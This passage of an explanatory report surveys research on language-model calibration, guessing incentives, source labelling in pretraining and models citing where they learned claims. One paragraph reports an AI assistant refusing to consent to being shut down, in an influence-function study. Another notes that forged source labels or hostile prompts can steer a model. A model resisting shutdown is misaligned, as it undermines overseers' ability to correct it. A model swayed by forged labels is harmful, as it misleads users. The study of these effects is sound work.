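gap = c − (share of those claims that are correct).

If a model states 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To get one figure for several levels of confidence, researchers usually average the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of claims at each level. If the same model makes another 300 claims at 60% confidence and 180 are right, the gap at that level is zero, and the average is (100 × 20 + 300 × 0)/400 = 5 points.

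Confidence can mean the number a model states when asked, or the probability it internally assigns to its answer. The stated number can be almost uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

A model's internal probabilities are often better calibrated than its stated confidence, at least before finetuning. If its high probabilities were all somewhat too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so pretraining pushes it to lower them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

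### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated model must make mistakes about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which it can't work out from anything else it knows. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every training document is accurate.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing is better even when p is tiny. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

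They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 70% sure would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer.

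The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on these tests. How much this explains models' behaviour depends on how closely developers train for such scores.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions that models answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper introducing the test, explains that it allows no search tools or supplied documents. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

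wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted),

so it leaves out everything the model got right. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 22% wrongly, or about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Google and Anthropic face much the same public benchmarks, so the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe can't fully explain why the rates differ so much.

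Developers can also reduce guessing without teaching a model many more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so these earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with those for Gemini and Claude.

The rate doesn't measure calibration, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. It also doesn't separate guesses from false beliefs. A model that learned a novelist's invention as fact and repeats it gets the same score as one that makes up an answer on the spot, although only the second had any uncertainty to express.

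### Why calibration is not source tracking

Suppose a model has learned 100 claims about harbours, 70 true ones from port registers and 30 false ones from novels. If it gives every claim 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the register claims from the novel claims. A model that retained information about which kind of text each claim came from could give the true claims 100% confidence and the false ones 0%, and it would also be perfectly calibrated.

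The Brier score does separate these models. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model that assigns 70% confidence to every claim scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the other scores 0, the best possible score. But a good Brier score doesn't prove that a model tracks where claims came from, because the model could have identified the false ones from their content.

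Good average calibration can also hide a few confident mistakes. Suppose a model states 1,000 claims at 95% confidence. Of these, 980 are ordinary claims, and 95% of them are right. The other 20 are claims the model has seen only in fiction, and all of them are wrong. The model is then right about 931 of the 1,000 claims, which is only 1.9 points below its stated confidence, so it looks well calibrated overall.

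A stated confidence of 70% doesn't show why a model is unsure. Two atlases might disagree, or the only source might be a novel. A user could check a third atlas to help resolve the disagreement, but more copies of the novel wouldn't add evidence.

A model could also identify a claim's source correctly and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might attribute a claim about an ocean to the novel it came from, then give a 99% probability that the claim is false, even though novelists usually get their geography right.

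### What confidence can stand in for

Confidence may still be useful when a model can't identify a claim's source. Many claims found only in fiction are rare, and a model is less likely to have learned a rare claim firmly. If it declines to answer whenever it is unsure, it will avoid repeating many of these claims, even if it can't identify them as fiction. Other claims, like the sailor's remark about the Atlantic, conflict with many records, so a model should have little confidence in them.

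*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests the first part of this argument, though with ordinary factual questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for answers that were either correct or openly uncertain. By itself, that rule would make never answering a safe strategy, but the model declined only 55% of the factual questions in PopQA. It was right on 40% of those it answered, up from 22% before training.

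Those figures imply that out of 100 questions, the model would have answered about 22 correctly and 78 wrongly before training, when it rarely declined. After training, it would answer about 18 correctly and 27 wrongly, and decline the rest. It lost about four right answers and avoided about 51 wrong ones, which it could do only if its confidence was related to whether it was correct. But 60% of the answers it still gave were wrong, so they were not reliable.

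Declining to answer when confidence is low can withhold obscure facts along with inventions. If a model's training data mentions a real harbour official once, in a port register, and an invented one once, in a novel, the model may have equally low confidence in both and decline to answer about either. A model that also retained information about the kind of source could still give the fact about the real official.

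A model's confidence is least useful for identifying made-up claims that its training text repeats. Slocum and colleagues' models mostly kept defending the false claims in their training documents. Training such a model to admit doubt would do little if it had none. A model that did doubt a source might not report that doubt well, since models' confidence barely predicted their accuracy when Ranjan and colleagues asked them which words were their own.

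A stricter test would train a model on realistic claims it couldn't check against anything else, half from novels and half from records. The claims in both halves would be worded alike and repeated equally often, and the questions wouldn't mention their source. If the model was equally confident about both halves, its confidence would reflect how often it had read a claim. If it was less confident about the claims from novels, it must have retained some information about the kind of source. The experimenter could then repeat only the fictional claims many more times and see whether the difference disappeared.

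## Labelling the source of each document during pretraining

Web crawls record the address of every page, but developers usually discard the addresses before pretraining. Metadata conditioning puts a label, such as the address, in front of each document. This gives the model direct information about its sources and takes little extra compute. Researchers have mostly used it to make training more efficient and have seldom checked whether it later helps a model tell fiction from reliable record.

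### One document, step by step

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple version of source labelling called MeCo. For a Wikipedia page, for example, the training program writes the site's domain name, a blank line, and then the page. The model reads all three, but the program computes the loss only on the page, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain name. In early trials, including the domain name in the loss made the model slightly worse on later tests.

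The label matters most when the text leaves its source unclear. In the earlier ocean example, a model that assigns equal probability to a story and a record gives "Atlantic" a probability of 0.46. With an informative label identifying the passage as a story, that probability rises to 0.9. If the story does say "Atlantic", the label reduces the loss on that word from −log₂ 0.46, or about 1.12 bits, to about 0.15 bits. Training therefore pushes the model to use the label, except where the passage has already made its source obvious.

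Users don't usually type a web address before a question, so the program leaves the labels out for the last tenth of training. This "cooldown" proved necessary. Gao and colleagues tested models of 1.6 billion parameters on ten benchmarks, without labels in the prompts. The model that had seen labels throughout training averaged 50.3%, while the one that had never seen any averaged 55.7%. The model trained with labels and then a cooldown averaged 56.7%.

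### Control codes and junk text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with control codes, taken from structure the text already had. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50. According to *BOLD* (2021), the "Wikipedia" code marked text from English Wikipedia, while "Opinion" and "Thought" each marked text from a Reddit forum. Starting a prompt with a code steers the model towards that kind of text.

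Keskar and colleagues also suggested using the codes in reverse, to estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembles. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | x) ∝ P(x | s) × P(s),

where x is the passage and s is a code. If a passage is nine times as probable after a code for stories as after a code for records, and the codes are equally common, there is a 90% chance that it belongs with the stories. This is a kind of source monitoring, but it relies on resemblance. A sea story written yesterday would score as well as one from the training text, so a high score doesn't show that the model remembers the passage.

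Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a label can also affect how much a model learns. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information the models stored. When each fact appeared 100 times and there was no other text, the models stored about one bit per parameter. When the training text contained seven parts junk to one part biography, they stored only a twentieth as much. Putting a special token in front of each biography raised this to half the amount stored without junk.

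Nobody had told the models that the token marked useful text. The token seems to help most with rare facts, because junk did much less harm when each fact appeared 1,000 times. But the text's usefulness had nothing to do with its truth, since all the people in the biographies were invented. A model might learn in the same way that a much-quoted series of novels is worth memorising.

### What a web address adds

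Gao and colleagues tested whether labels help with real web text. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a model trained without them on 240 billion, using 33% less data. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the benchmark closest to the question of truth. Source labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training on more data, or on more carefully selected data, raised it to 37.8% without labels, so the improvement may not come from better judgement of sources.

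Labels also let a user steer the finished model. On commonsense questions with no worked examples, it got 54.7% right without an address. Putting a trivia site's address in front of the question raised the score to 60.9%, while 4chan's address lowered it only to 53.6%. With Wikipedia's address, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic output than an ordinary model with no address.

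A made-up web address for a quiz site also worked, improving scores on commonsense questions by about 6 points. Because the site doesn't exist, the model can't have been recalling documents from it and must have inferred from the name what such a site would be like.

Yet the names themselves contribute nothing to the efficiency gain. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered it to 56.2%. The benefit seems to come largely from grouping documents by source, whether or not the model can tell from the label what the source is. (Labels for each document's topic worked about as well, so the grouping needn't be by source either.)

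Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did with random reliability tags. Or it may organise what it learns better without learning how good any group is. Only the first explanation would involve judging sources, and benchmark averages can't distinguish between the two.

### Which labels help

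Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because their data, models and evaluation software differed from Gao's. In their tests, a MeCo model and an unlabelled one both averaged 46.7%.

Their own method used full web addresses and mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training. It raised the average to 47.8%, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the unlabelled one 46.7%. Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, didn't speed up training. The topic and format labels were still useful for steering the model trained with them, which improved from 46.7% to 47.5% when the prompt included a suitable label. This is relevant here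 because a document's format is more closely related than its address to whether it is fiction, speculation or reliable record.

Those labels may have been too coarse. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found in *Beyond URLs* (2025) that finer quality scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did, and that finer topic labels also helped. Five meaningless tokens, identical for every document, helped too, raising the average from 46.7% to 47.1%. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, so it had apparently learned to use them to encode quality. Some of the benefit of labelling may therefore not require information about the source.

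*Beyond URLs* also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. Rough quality scores and fine topic labels sped up training when used this way, but URLs barely did. Predicting the label is closer to source monitoring, because the model has to work out the label from the text. It may also make the model better at answering later questions about sources, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues could recover a tag from their model's activations only when the tag had come after the alias.

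The study then used small classifiers to predict a document's topic, quality and author from the models' activations. The classifiers did worst on the model trained without labels, so labelling seems to improve how well a model represents the document it is reading. But the models were processing the document at the time, so the result doesn't show that a model can remember what kind of text it learned a claim from.

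### When labels do harm

A model that always has a label gets less practice at working out the source itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so they could control exactly what the label revealed.

They generated strings of symbols in five steps, choosing between two sets of rules at each step, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Half of the training strings began with a label identifying the rules for the first one, three or five steps, and the rest had no label. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically:

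| Steps the training labels identified | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When the prompt had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. Linear probes suggest this was because their activations at that length held almost no information about which rules had produced the string, whereas the unlabelled model's activations did contain this information. With longer prompts, the labelled models mostly caught up, and some did better than the unlabelled one. Average loss on unlabelled text was the same for all the models, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

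Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two, as in the mixture formula. Labels make it easier for the model to learn which answers are typical of each source, P(answer | s), but give it less training in inferring the source from the prompt, P(s | prompt).

The classifiers in *Beyond URLs* worked better on labelled models, which seems to contradict this account. But they read each document up to its hundredth token, by which point the disadvantage in the artificial languages had mostly gone. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no gain from addresses on short prompts, which also fits the account, though no result on real text was as bad as the drop from 81% to zero. If some of the effect carries over to real text, it will be worst for short questions such as "What is the largest ocean?", which give a model very little from which to infer what kind of text should answer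 them.

### Testing whether the model remembers the label

None of these studies involved asking a model whether a claim it had learned came from fiction. A direct test needs claims that the model can classify only by using the source label. The events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues made up would work, because the documents about them read like ordinary news and reference material.

An experimenter could pretrain two models on the same documents, one with labels marking half of the events as fiction and the other half as record, and one without labels. A second pair of models would swap the two halves, in case some events were more believable than others. Some documents labelled as fiction should also contain true facts, or the label would just mean "false". Sutradhar and Roger also put their tag on true facts, for much the same reason. After a cooldown, the experimenter would ask all the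 models, without any label, what happened in each event, whether it really happened, and what kind of text reported it.

The effect of the labels on belief is

(R − F) with labels − (R − F) without labels,

where R is the share of the "record" events that a model treats as real, and F is the same share for the "fiction" events. If R is 80% and F is 50% with labels, and both are 80% without them, the effect is 30 percentage points.

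However, F could be low either because the model knows that the events are fictional or because it cannot recall them without the label, as seems to happen with document tags in finetuning. If the model describes an event correctly and adds that it comes from a story, it has learned that the event is fictional. If it can describe the event only when the prompt includes the label, it has tied the claim to the label but has not learned to report where the claim came from.

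As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest study is *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. *MAPLE* then asked the models questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency releases census numbers, and measured how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries.

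When the prompt named the country, a model with 3 billion parameters made the right shift for 24.1% of pairs if it had trained with labels and 21.4% if it hadn't. For models with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Labelled training therefore made the models slightly better at using a source given in the prompt. The test didn't cover whether they could supply the source themselves. Both answers to its questions were also true somewhere, whereas a novelist's invention is false if it contradicts a fact.

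Finetuning experiments give reason to doubt that a "fiction" label would be enough. Mayne and colleagues attached warnings to false claims, including labels calling them fiction, but the warnings did little to stop models from believing the claims. In a large Qwen model, average belief in six made-up claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% with warnings and to 92.4% without them. Putting the denial in the claim itself mostly prevented the false belief, for example by writing that the singer Ed Sheeran did not win an Olympic medal.

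In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers suggest that models may have seen too few annotated documents in pretraining to learn what the annotations imply. They propose pretraining on warnings about many claims, along with other documents that consistently describe those claims as false. Their small trial of this idea gave mixed or negative results.

They also describe rough early experiments with retracted scientific papers, which often carry a notice at the top much like their warnings. Some models repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. If this result is confirmed, a model can identify a source as unreliable without applying that information to the claims it learned from the source. But the training text may also have included copies of these papers from before the retraction and articles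 discussing them.

A label can also influence training without appearing in the text. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained a small add-on network to alter a model's weight updates during finetuning so that the model answers as if it had been told the documents were fictional. When Qwen3-8B was finetuned with the add-on on new documents that carried no warning, it identified their claims as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% when it was finetuned with written warnings and no add-on.

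This is good evidence that a model's weights can store a claim together with its epistemic status, even though ordinary training often fails to put both there. It is weaker evidence of source monitoring, because the model attributes claims to whatever origin Penman's add-on supplies. In another version, the add-on trained the model to attribute the same kinds of claim to a safety evaluation by the research group Redwood Research. The method therefore depends on someone already knowing which documents are fiction.

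### Mixed sites and forged labels

A web address is a poor guide to whether a document is fiction, speculation or reliable record, because one site can host many kinds of text. An online library may offer both novels and atlases, and an encyclopedia may describe both a novel's plot and a real ocean. An address can also mislead when text is republished on another site, as The Onion's joke about eating rocks was.

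More detailed labels would help with some of this. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes pretraining documents that begin with their content type, language, domain and source. The content types include "Book", "Paper" and "Web", so a novel and an atlas could both be labelled "Book" and differ only in the other fields. But even a perfect label for a whole novel wouldn't show which of its claims are fictional.

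Detailed labels can also take a lot of computing to produce. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short topic for every document, which took about as much computing as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labelling each passage as fiction, speculation or record would probably take at least as much, and the labelling model would make mistakes, especially with realistic fiction.

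Anyone who can write in the prompt can forge a label. A model might treat a rumour as more reliable if an encyclopedia's web address is typed above it, and Gao's made-up quiz site suggests that the address needn't be real. Leaving labels out of the prompt doesn't remove the problem, because the model then infers the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that this inference "belongs to whoever writes the context". For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make a model continue as if the text came from Reddit.

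Castillo and colleagues' remedy is to give the labels a separate input. In their 3-billion-parameter model, one network processes the labels and passes information to the network that generates the text, but nothing in the text can change how the first network processes them. Steering the model through this input still worked under hostile prompts that defeated ordinary prompting on comparable models. The labels describe the content of each short stretch of text, such as its subject. Castillo and colleagues didn't test labels for sources. By default, their model predicts its own labels from the text so far, so a misleading document could still influence the labels unless the developer or user sets them.

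## Training a model to cite where it learned a claim

In intrinsic citation, a model answers a question from its weights and names the training document that supports the answer. If it had learned about the Atlantic from the sailor's novel, it would give the novel's title without having the novel in its prompt. In metadata conditioning, by contrast, the model reads source labels but usually doesn't have to produce them.

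Most AI products that cite sources search for relevant pages, add them to the prompt and have the model link to the ones that support its answer. Readers can check these links, but the model may have ignored the pages and answered from its weights, and a search can't show where it learned something in training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) proposed intrinsic citation to solve these problems in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*.

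Models are bad at citing where they learned a claim without special training. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 three examples of answers with citations and had it cite from memory. On questions about Wikipedia articles, whose titles are easier to guess because they are often just the name of the subject, 23% of its citations supported its claims. On questions about scientific papers, none of its citations were right.

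### Tying an identifier to each fact

Khalifa and colleagues wrote their training text about invented people, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Each person had six facts, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. Each of the 100,000 documents mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. A document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

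Their method, source-aware training, has two stages. First, the model continues pretraining on documents that contain their identifiers. Then it finetunes on questions followed by an answer and an identifier, which trains it to raise

P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer).

The finetuning questions covered half of the documents, and the test covered the other half, which the model had read but never practised citing. The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. When citing a document, it could choose only from identifiers that existed.

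Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly. When the identifier comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions.

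A surname in the question reveals three letters of the document's identifier, but more than 500 documents would typically share those letters. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, so it must have learned real links between facts and identifiers.

Another version put the identifier only at the end of the document, but trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. For example, after answering that Joslyn Valdez studied at Harvard, the model would recite the next sentence, about Ellie Kemp's career, and then the identifier. This worked reasonably well, and it resembles how people recall the details around a memory to work out its source.

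The training made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Some of this damage occurred even without identifiers, because the biographies are so unlike normal writing. Repeating the identifier after every sentence did the most damage and lengthened the training text by about 80%. Reciting the document did less damage but made the answers longer.

All these results depended on showing the model three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. If a document's sentences always appear in the same order, the model can learn to produce the identifier from that exact sequence of words, which a question doesn't contain. Reordering probably helps the model link each fact to the identifier separately. But it doesn't prepare the model for facts in new wording, and real questions rarely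 use a document's own words.

### Training in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested citation on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Repeating the identifier after each fact had worked on the biographies, but here it gave the right paper only 2.5% of the time.

Their alternative, active indexing, uses a language model to write extra training text in two directions. For the source-to-fact direction, the language model writes questions that name a document and ask about something in it, such as how a television series fits into the career described in "Jack Arnold (director)". For the fact-to-source direction, it takes related passages from several documents and writes a question whose answer combines them, with the source's title after each claim. The question doesn't name the documents, so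 the model being trained has to supply the titles itself.

The table gives citation precision for Qwen2.5 7B. For the Wikipedia and web questions, precision is the share of citations that supported the claim. For the other questions, it is the share that named the one document the question came from.

| Training before citation finetuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
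|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Training from fact to source helped more, as one would expect, since citing requires that direction. Using both directions usually worked best, but it also used almost twice as much generated text, which may explain part of the gain. Larger models also did better. On the invented documents, precision rose from 10.5% with 3 billion parameters to 30.8% with 14 billion.

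In a separate experiment on the invented documents, precision was still rising when the generated text reached 16 times the length of the originals. Repeating the original documents instead raised the model's accuracy at identifying a document from its full text from 27% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy at identifying the source of its own answer from 8% to 6%. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%. A model can therefore memorise which title belongs to which document and still usually fail to trace a fact to its source. Paraphrasing the documents helped, but not as much as also training the model to use the titles.

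Active indexing did little extra harm to the model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 6.7 to 26.5 after training on the invented documents alone. Training on the same documents without titles raised it to 32.2, so the narrow subject matter seems to have caused most of the damage. The main drawback was computing time, with the longest run taking 320 GPU-hours, compared with 43 for simply adding titles.

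Search is still more accurate than relying on the model's weights when the search results are good. On the invented documents, a model with good search results answered 62% of questions correctly, against 32% for the model relying on its weights. With poor search results, the search model's accuracy fell to 20%. A model trained to use both search results and its weights answered 59% correctly with good results and 36% with poor ones.

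### Plausible but wrong titles

Some wrong citations look like guesses based on the subject of the claim. For a claim about Boston's efforts to widen internet access, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which didn't contain the claim. A reader who didn't open the document would have no reason to suspect the citation was wrong.

To see how much the model relied on such guesses, Huang and colleagues ordered all 6,822 titles by how closely they resembled each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. The model's precision was 56% when the correct title was among the most similar and about 40% when many others were more similar. The model evidently used the titles as clues, but it had also learned links that couldn't be guessed from them.

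### Naming a dataset instead of a document

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor with an easier goal, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to name the dataset behind an answer. The models saw each training example in two forms, one with a special marker in front and a dataset tag after the answer. Putting the marker before a new question makes the model add a tag to its answer.

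With five datasets, the models chose the right tag about 96% of the time. But a classifier with 1 billion parameters scored about 98% without access to the models' weights. The test questions were also new to the models, so a correct tag may show only that a model recognises which dataset a question resembles. When the researchers restricted answers to a single letter, the models still chose the right tags, while the outside methods failed. That comparison seems unfair, because the outside methods apparently had only the answer, while the models also had the question.

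As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested intrinsic citation at the scale of real pretraining. Mo and colleagues leave open whether their tags would work for millions of sources. In Huang and colleagues' work, precision on the invented documents was 47% for a model trained on those alone and 24% for one trained on all four collections. A larger collection may make citing harder, but the amount of generated text per document may also have differed between the two models. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) tries to build traces of the training data into how a model makes predictions, but so far it follows only individual tokens and leaves whole documents to future work.

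### Matching an answer against the training text

Researchers can also trace answers without retraining the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the entire training text of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that text has 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly 12,000 times as many as Huang and colleagues used.

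The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow each position. It looks up a passage by finding where it would fall in the index and checking how much of it matches the neighbouring entries. It keeps the longest matches, gives priority to those with rare words, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

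A match proves that the words were in the training text, and the user can often open the web page to see what kind of source it was. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But the line is famous from a film of *The Hobbit*, so the model could have learned it from many other pages. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it. "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" might match a novel, a quiz forum and a page listing common mistakes, and the tool can't determine which affected the model.

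Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name broke up the match.

Searching by meaning avoids that problem but can confuse a document on the right subject with one that contains the fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested this by training nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Some variants kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct document in its top ten for 37% of answers, and a ranking model trained to reject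 the misleading variants did so for 52%. These averages include questions that the researchers disguised, for example with role-play or irrelevant text. Even a correct result shows only that a document supports the answer, because the ranking doesn't test what the model would have answered without it.

### Estimating each document's influence

Influence functions address that question of cause. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its training had included a particular document slightly less or slightly more. In a common form, the influence of a document z on an answer q is

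∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss and ∇L lists how the loss changes as each weight changes. Ignoring H for a moment, suppose a model has two weights, with ∇L(q) = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (0.3, −0.1). The score is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.5. It is positive, so training on the document should also make the answer more likely. H adjusts for how sharply the loss on the whole training text would change if the weights moved. For a large model H is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

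Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test examined an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew why they have to leave. The scene shares few words with the answer, so exact matching would have missed it. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing".

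This suggests that fiction about AI can affect an assistant's replies, but it is weaker evidence than retraining a model without such fiction would provide. The researchers searched only part of the training text, and they calculated influence on the pretrained model even though a finetuned model wrote the reply. They also found that influence was spread over many passages and fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

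In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions by retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the first model had learned, they tested whether influence functions could find the missing sentences. At best, 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves. With one method, 66% mentioned only one half. That method also often gave high ranks to very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because of how it adjusts for the size of each sentence's effect.

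Filtering out the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, but a model can also infer an answer from related facts or from how often a name appears, in which case there may be no document that taught it the fact. Widely repeated claims cause a different problem. If a hundred pages contain the same error, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can appear to have no influence even though together they taught the model the error.

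A document can also influence an answer without stating it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact, even for a model with 8 billion parameters. A user checking a claim needs a document that states it, while a developer trying to remove a false belief needs the documents that caused it.

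### A correct citation to an invented source

Several of these tests reward a model or a search method for tracing a made-up fact to a made-up document. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly gave 19 May 2023 as the date of Copenhagen's last basketball game of the season, but cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen. The correct source was an invented article, "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". Citing it would have earned full marks, but a reader could not have told from the title that the article was made up.

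Software could look up the kind of source if developers recorded it for each document. Dataset tags would make this easier, because developers usually know what a whole dataset contains. One of Mo and colleagues' five datasets consists of facts about invented authors, so a claim with that dataset's tag is made up.

With such records, researchers could score whether a citation names the right kind of source as well as the right document. A model that attributed the sailor's remark to the wrong sea novel would name the wrong document but the right kind of source. The Copenhagen citation is a worse mistake because it presents an invention as an encyclopedia's record.

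Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by training models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A missing citation could then serve as a warning. But their test required the model to complete an existing identifier after every answer. Under that rule, a model could cite a Wikipedia article for something a novelist invented. For missing citations to serve as warnings, the model would have to learn when to cite nothing.
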